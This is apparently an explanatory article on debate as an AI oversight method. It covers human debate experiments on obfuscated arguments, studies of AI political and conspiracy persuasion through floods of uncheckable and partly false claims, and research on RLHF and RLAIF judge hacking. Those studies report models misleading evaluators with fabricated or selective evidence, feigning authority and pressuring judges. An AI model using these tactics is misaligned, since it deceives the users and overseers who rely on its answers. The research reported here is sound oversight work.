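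The researchers looked for puzzles that debaters could answer with confidence but attentive judges often got wrong. They rejected one about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could explain it. Several others turned out to have more than one reasonable answer. Later, the debaters could ask a "question-definer" what the wording of a puzzle meant. This person knew about as much physics as a judge and did not see the debate.

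In each debate, one person honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage rather than one that would show up only in a large sample.

Finding suitable judges was difficult. The first, online workers from Mechanical Turk, tended to hurry. Workers from another site, Positly, also judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. Barnes and Christiano then began screening judges with two short tests. A judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the puzzle themselves.

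In some of the early debates, even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters did not reliably choose the right answer.

### Evasion and shifting definitions

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant and added a new question.

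Barnes and colleagues responded by dividing debates into rounds. Each side supported its position with two to four short claims and then raised objections to the other side's claims. A disputed objection could become the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest disagreement, so a debater could no longer win by steering attention elsewhere.

However, the short claims made ambiguous words easier to exploit. The dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together had already displaced that much. The dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice if the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, and that it meant the ice and air together if the honest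 debater denied that the water would spill over.

The remedy was *cross-examination*, in which researchers save a copy of an AI system when it makes a statement in a debate, so that its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater claims there are five. One way to get five is to count three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice. Under cross-examination, the dishonest debater has to say whether "between" includes 5, and the honest debater can attack either answer. Leaving out 5 means the second range contains only one prime, while including it makes the ranges overlap, so their totals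 can't simply be added.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so when an answer surprised the other side, the human debaters went back to the statement in question and replayed the debate from there. The researchers also proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

Barnes and Christiano also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because exposing it will win the points back. A dishonest debater who keeps questioning a sound argument will only lose points.

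The other rule discouraged exaggerated confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater will win 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a logarithmic score, which severely penalizes confident mistakes. In this example, the dishonest debater loses more than 260 times as much by exaggerating when the claim is false as they gain when it is true, so the honest debater does better on average.

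### An argument that survived the rules

These rules work if the honest debater can find the flaw. Under cross-examination, a dishonest debater must either contradict earlier answers or commit to every detail of the argument, and if they commit, the honest debater is supposed to go straight to the false detail. With an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater can commit to everything and answer consistently without being caught, because the honest debater doesn't know which detail is false. The payment rule then hurts the honest debater, who keeps paying to search and usually finds nothing.

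In an early example, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster at the same height, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which should make its water go farther. Arguing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

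A specialist in fluids might have found the flaw immediately, so one person's failure to find it is weak evidence that it was hard to locate. But evasion can't explain the failure, since Barnes was not hiding anything from herself. A judge could also have ignored the Bernoulli argument and accepted the simpler one about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on judges doing this, because a judge who doesn't understand a subject may be unable to weigh one whole argument against another.

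By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for constructing such arguments. The dishonest debater chooses a related claim that is about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, and that sounds like something an honest debater would say. They argue for the claim, argue that it implies their answer, and repeat the process. As with the covered coins, the honest debater can't tell which of the two arguments contains the flaw. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater will either be defending something true or have a collection of relevant, unchallenged false claims that can be used to support almost anything.

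### A small example

Barnes and Christiano drew arguments of this kind as trees for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below it are supposed to imply its own dishonest answer.

This tree is an illustration, not one of theirs. A ball on a string circles a fixed pole on a smooth, level table. As the string winds around the pole, the free part gets shorter. The dishonest answer is that the ball speeds up, much as a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. The argument uses *angular momentum*, a measure of how much an object is moving around a point.

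- **Claim 1:** The ball's angular momentum around the center of the pole stays the same.
  - **1a:** Only a force with a twisting effect around the center can change it.
  - **1b:** The string pulls the ball toward the center, so it has no twisting effect.
- **Claim 2:** If the angular momentum stays the same, the ball speeds up.
  - **2a:** The angular momentum is the ball's mass times its speed times the length of the free string.
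  - **2b:** The mass stays the same and the string gets shorter, so the speed must increase.

In fact, the ball's speed does not change, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion and so changes only its direction. A reader who understands this knows that the argument is wrong but may not see where the error is.

The false claim is 1b. The string leaves the pole at its edge, so it pulls the ball toward the edge instead of the center. If the free string is one meter long and the pole has a radius of two centimeters, the pull is only about one degree away from the center, but this steadily reduces the ball's angular momentum. By the time half a meter of string is left, the ball has lost half its angular momentum.

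A good physicist could find this flaw, so the tree is not an obfuscated argument. One way is to start from the right answer, that the ball's speed stays the same, and work through the claims. If the speed stays the same while the string gets shorter, 2a implies that the angular momentum must fall, so claim 1 is false. To prevent this, a dishonest debater must choose claims that could be true or false even if the ball's speed doesn't change. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws in their own trees except by checking every point. Near the top of each tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

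### What the judge sees

As with the covered coins, an honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow will almost always end up at a true claim. The dishonest debater then says the claim is true, and the honest debater can say only that it has a small chance of being false. The judge examines it, finds nothing wrong and sides with the dishonest debater. A few more flaws would not help the honest debater much. If eight of the 256 claims at the end of a tree were false, the honest debater would still reach one of them only about 3% of the time.

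When an honest debater says that a dishonest opponent's long argument must contain a mistake but can't find it, the judge sees almost the same debate as when a dishonest debater says this about an honest opponent's long, correct argument.

A simple rule can't give the right result for both obfuscated arguments and honest long ones. Under the 2019 rules, judges had to accept an argument if the other side could not show a flaw, which lets obfuscated arguments win. If judges instead rejected every long argument that an opponent doubted, honest debaters would lose whenever they needed one.

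Honest arguments also grew long in the two partial trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for comparison. One tree already had about 30 points with less than half of it expanded. The other, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 points, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough for a judge to decide. This second tree also had a weak point that would probably have lost the debate if the judge had ruled on it. To repair it, the honest debater would have had to go back and discuss gravity and the upward push of both the water and the air.

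In the first of these trees, the two sides hardly disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches. Their largest difference was about 100% against 96%, so the judge had to be very confident to favor the honest side. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater wins only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% sure, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

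Another possible warning sign is that an obfuscated argument doesn't reflect the debater's own reasons for believing the answer, though honest debaters also have to leave out their real reasons when these depend on shortcuts the judge would not understand.

### Knowledge that an expert cannot spell out

Barnes and Christiano's explanation is that an expert may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. The expert has concepts that make the reasoning much shorter, and may trust those concepts because they have worked in many earlier cases. If the dishonest argument uses different concepts, this experience may not help the expert find its flaw.

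An experienced physicist may quickly see that the ball puzzle is easier to solve by asking whether the string adds energy than by calculating angular momentum. Barnes described a similar disagreement to Filan, in which neither debater has a step-by-step proof. One says that, in his experience, energy arguments solve a certain kind of problem more reliably than arguments about forces, and the other says that, in her experience, arguments about forces are more reliable.

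In principle, they could debate this the way they would debate the number of primes. One side would state how well its method had worked on each half of all past problems, and the other would challenge one of the two figures. But people don't remember every problem they have solved, and an efficient AI system wouldn't keep a complete record of its training either. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought debate would need to be supplemented with a method that could check what a system had learned from many examples.

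A reader of their 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the expert's reasons might be hard to defend. An example is a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach gets messy and another is cleaner. The expert's suspicion helps little unless the judge can understand the reason for it. Barnes told Filan that an odd argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

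Another reader proposed that both sides write out their complete arguments before the debate, so each could quote contradictions or unsupported statements from the other's. Barnes replied that this works, but only if the arguments are short enough to write out in full.

### How strong the evidence is

Irving and others had already pointed out that finding the best reply in a debate might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano claimed to add only that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, with arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

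They did not publish a success rate, so readers cannot know how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges or how often an honest debater found the flaw. Barnes told a reader who asked that they had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts. The same reader noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the tree about the ball were what one would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. That could happen because the obfuscated argument succeeded or because the honest debater had not looked hard enough for the flaw.

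In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said that she and her colleagues had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the method worked. They had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and become convinced enough to move on to other work. She hoped someone would test whether people fail to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. But she thought a negative result might not be convincing, because people don't usually reason this way, while AI systems trained to debate might become very good at it.

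Later human debates have not filled this gap. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes experiments from 2022 and 2023 that had different results on whether debate helps judges. Both used questions about short stories, where a debater can often settle a point by quoting the text, so they are not a good test of arguments whose flaws nobody can locate.

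## Persuasion by more claims than a listener can check

In an obfuscated argument, an expert can't find the false claim however hard they look. A false claim that anyone could check in a few minutes can also escape notice if it comes with so many others that nobody has time to check them all.

Suppose a speaker makes 20 factual claims in ten minutes, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take an hour. If exactly one claim is false and a listener checks three at random, the listener has an 85% chance of missing the false one. Debaters call the tactic of making more claims than a listener can check a "Gish gallop", after Duane Gish, an American creationist known for it.

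Random checks work much better against a careless speaker than against one who tells the truth 19 times and lies about the point that matters most. If ten of the 20 claims were false, three checks would catch at least one of them 89% of the time.

Twenty listeners could check the 20 claims in three minutes by taking one each, but 20 experts would get no closer to finding which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. A proof also fails if one step is false, whereas the claims in a political argument are often separate reasons for the same conclusion, so an opponent who disproves five of them still has to answer the other 15.

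### What made AI models persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on how AI models persuade people. The experiments covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that was trying to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

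The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, the most of the eight. Some techniques from research on persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

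The researchers also made models more persuasive by using 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the listener's views and background added less than half a point.

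The changes that made models more persuasive usually also led them to make more factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim, which produced 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. At three minutes a claim, one person would have needed about 23,000 hours to check them all, or nearly 12 years of full-time work.

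Two professional fact-checkers tested this method on 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84. These correlations are high enough for comparing large groups of conversations, but they don't show that the model judged any particular claim correctly. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so the results may apply less well to the other models.

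Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share was often lower where persuasion was higher. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. At those rates, focusing on facts and evidence raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to nine or ten, and the number of accurate claims from fewer than eight to about 15.

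Choosing replies with the predictor lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the combinations of model, training and instruction that persuaded people most, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

### Did the false claims do the persuading?

These results have two possible explanations. False claims may be especially persuasive, perhaps because a speaker can invent exactly the fact an argument needs. Or a model producing as many claims as possible may run out of true ones and add false ones that are no more persuasive than the true ones.

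Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. They told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the increase amounted to only one extra inaccurate claim in every 40.

They also compared all the conditions in their experiments and found that, among those with the same total number of claims, the ones with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. But no experiment varied the truth of the claims while keeping their number and relevance the same, so particular false claims could still have changed people's minds. The experiments also don't fully isolate the effect of the number of claims, because an instruction to use facts may change how long, organized or confident the messages are.

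### AI against expert human persuaders

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of quantity more directly by slowing the AI down. It compared AI models with 295 human persuaders. Some were ordinary people, and others had won an online persuasion tournament, competed in world debating championships or worked as professional canvassers. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash bonuses. The 6,923 people whom the humans and AI models tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The study appeared in June 2026 and was still a preprint when the researchers revised it in November.

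In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. The championship debaters' effect was 6 points smaller. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. They also limited some AI models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

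| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |

Slowing the AI erased its advantage over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. At three minutes each, 37 claims would take almost two hours to check, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

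The limits affected more than the number of claims. Listeners enjoyed talking to the slowed AI less and felt less understood, although their ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why more claims persuade people. Each claim might persuade them a little, a longer list might be more likely to include one that matters to the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

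Listeners' sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

In a separate experiment, AI changed opinions by 5.9 points more than the professional canvassers did. In another, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

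When the researchers contacted people from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Persuading people of what is true and what is false

A stream of claims that a listener can't check may also correct a mistake. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

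A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading, and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The conversations usually weakened participants' belief in the conspiracy theory, but most still believed it afterward, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*.

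Costello, Pennycook, Rand and other researchers later tested whether AI could use the same method to spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

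The first three experiments used GPT-4o. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for | False claims when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

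Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about equally good at moving people toward the theory and away from it. Participants rated its arguments for the theory as stronger than its arguments against it. With the instruction, its arguments against the theory worked about as well as before, but its arguments for the theory lost most of their effect.

Part of that loss came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as asked. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% of the standard version's.

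This suggests that some of the persuasion came from false claims, which seems to conflict with the results on political issues. One possible reason is that both sides of a political issue usually have plenty of true facts to use. Fewer true facts support a false conspiracy theory, so having to be accurate limits a speaker more. But the instruction may have changed the arguments in other ways, and the model's cooperation may have depended on the theory.

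A fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When arguing for the theories, Google's Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and raised belief by 16 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points. The models differ in many other ways, but making more false claims didn't guarantee more persuasion. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points.

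A speaker can also mislead people with true claims. In the quarter of conversations where GPT-4o's claims for a theory were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. For example, someone arguing that airliners spray chemicals on the public could truthfully say that governments have paid for cloud seeding, but leave out that the trails behind airliners are ordinary condensation. Checking each claim wouldn't reveal the flaw, which is in the step from the facts to the conclusion, so the listener would have to notice the missing fact.

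In the first experiment, the researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them and had the AI rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. So people gave up what they had just learned, but the correction came immediately and covered every false claim. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to check the claims.

### What a warning can do

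People who can't check every claim might at least be more cautious when they know someone is trying to persuade them. But a warning that an AI will try to persuade them gives less information than a warning that a program contains a bug, because the AI's claims may all be true.

Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether labels affect how much a chatbot persuades people. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points, practically the same, with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI.

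Another group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They said they had argued back more in their minds, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative.

A more general warning may also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that AI models can sound confident, be instructed to persuade and present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Adding which side the AI would take made no significant difference. Measured in points, the combined reduction was only about two on a 100-point scale, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

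Neither study shows that warnings help people tell true claims from false ones. Warned people may discount everything they hear, including claims that would have corrected a mistake. Suppose a chatbot moves people 12 points toward whatever it argues for, and it argues for the truth in 80% of conversations. On average, it moves people 7.2 points toward the truth. A warning that halved its influence would reduce that benefit to 3.6 points. If the chatbot argued for the truth in only 20% of conversations, it would move people away from the truth on average, and the same warning would halve that harm.

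Both studies also concerned political opinions, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that their kind of warning depends on whoever runs the chatbot honestly disclosing its purpose. They therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

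## AI systems trained to win the approval of weaker judges

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told AI models to change people's minds. A model can also become more convincing without that instruction if developers train it to win the approval of judges who can't always tell whether it is right. *Judge hacking* means winning more of a judge's approval without being right more often.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a *reward model* that predicts how people would rate other answers. Developers then adjust the original model over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

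### What happened to wrong answers after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who check a model's answers. They used two tasks where they knew what was correct. In the first, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, another small model wrote a program to solve a problem.

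Evaluators judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

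Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in a much longer set, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple tests.

| | Reading, judgments of similar arguments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
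|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up choosing wrongly between two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

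Training had removed many of the signs of error evaluators relied on. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence. Afterward, such arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selective evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

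Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves. Success at finding planted flaws, like those in Pvote, may therefore be weak evidence of an ability to find flaws that training produces by accident.

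### Why approval favors errors that the judge misses

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty are right, 30 contain an error that the judge usually catches, and ten contain an error that the judge usually misses. The judge approves all the right answers, 10% of the answers with the first kind of error and 80% of the answers with the second, for a total of 71. If training makes the model's future answers resemble those 71, about 85% of them will be right, up from 60%. But the judge will accept about 61% of the wrong ones, up from 28%, because training will have removed most of the errors that the judge usually catches.

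Training on approval can therefore improve a model while making its remaining errors harder to catch. It makes the model worse when answers with a misleading habit win approval more often than correct answers do. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong and shows the habit, the rest are right, and the judge approves 99% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. If each round of training keeps answers in proportion to their approval, wrong answers with the habit will be as common as right answers after about 48 rounds, and will make up more than 99% of answers after 100.

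Training strengthens whatever the judge approved, so a model can learn to make persuasive but flawed arguments without any intention to deceive. It doesn't need to detect what the judge misses, or even that its answer is wrong. A model trained this way may therefore be unable to identify where its own argument fails.

To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

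### A challenge to the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems in the experiment's code. The reading model saw only a small part of each story during training, because the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to fewer than 500. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it classified about 87% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

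The reward models scored the argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, without the story, so they could not reward an answer for being correct. The model could raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, and let Llama reason before it answered. Llama's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original decline therefore seems to have depended on the older model or how it answered, as well as on the missing text.

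The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming training, and they accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was not given the story because human judges in an earlier study had not seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help and that the original paper had not mentioned the restriction.

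Their criticism makes the reading experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, since developers normally try to give a model the information it needs. It is better evidence about training on questions where neither the model nor the reward can determine the right answer, so the model can only become more persuasive. The human evaluators did have the whole passage, but at a normal reading speed they could have read only about a fifth of it in three minutes.

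### Google DeepMind's debate training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a judge that had all the information it needed but was less capable than the model it judged. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters. Developers use it because people are too slow and expensive to judge everything.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

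In the simplest version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favor. The reward kept rising throughout training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to sound authoritative, to declare some problems faulty, and to add remarks that looked like someone else's assessment of its solution. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

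In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read each solution and wrote a short objection before the judge voted. The solver and critic split the judge's votes, so if the solver received 0.75 of them, the critic received 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers produced a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's approval without a critic and training on the correct answers.

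A gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not fall later. Developers need a judge mainly when they don't have the correct answers, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

The researchers also had the model write its solutions as short, numbered steps, which should have made each step easier for the judge to check. Without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took up effort the model needed for the mathematics.

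In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win approval than defending a mistake. This is encouraging, but they did not test a model that had learned a dishonest habit in earlier training, which is harder to undo than an instruction.

### When the critic hacks the judge

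Debate adds a second participant who can mislead the judge. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post about the research that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting objections to 50, 100 or 150 words. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit could also prevent a critic from making a good objection.

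The critic's instructions had little effect on what it learned. One version told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both critics pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems and rarely admitted that a solution was right.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behavior. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts, since developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. They are less happy that the critic also used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule in its favor.

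Another team, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, reported in July 2026 that the solver can improve even when the critic misleads the judge. They trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on easier mathematics problems, with a much weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Even so, the solver's accuracy rose, and by more than when the solver alone addressed the judge. With a stronger judge, the critic's influence grew more slowly and the training methods gave similar results. The team ran each method only once, so the comparison is tentative.

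Training can work with a poor judge because it compares answers with one another. Suppose the judge approves only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but it is four times as likely to approve a right solution as a wrong one, so training still favors right solutions. The same judge would be too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a particular solution.

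### Selecting the best of many answers

In a 2026 study, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that takes less computation. For each question, an AI model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model judged the resulting debates. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of several solutions the judge most approved of, and if the critic chose its objections in a similar way. Choosing from more candidates resembles training for longer.

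The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to argue and a smaller Qwen model to judge. The 28 questions covered programming, visual logic puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, choosing the solutions with the highest approval from the judge raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming questions, even though the judge's approval went up.

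Adding a critic reduced judge hacking in programming and Lean. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean. On programming and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the solver the same amount of extra space to think, so the extra text alone did not explain the gains. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more.

Choosing the critic's most effective objections made no measurable difference overall compared with using a critic that simply followed its instructions. Arcadia Alignment does not rule out a benefit from training a critic, since noise from so few questions could hide a small one. The benefit might also appear only after the solver has learned to beat an untrained critic.

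In one published example, a critic helped the judge without being right. The problem asks for the average length of a random walk on a star-shaped network, starting at the center and ending once every point has been visited. In the smallest relevant case, the star has two arms with one point each, and the solver's formula gives an average of six steps. One critique also calculated six and found no error in that case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated four, which was also incorrect, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

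The correct answer is five. The first step reaches one of the two points. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps, back to the center and out again, and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails in this case, but its own figure was wrong. The judge reached the right verdict by trusting a faulty calculation, and might have been just as impressed by a faulty objection to a correct formula.

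### Judges who check the critic and judges who repeat it

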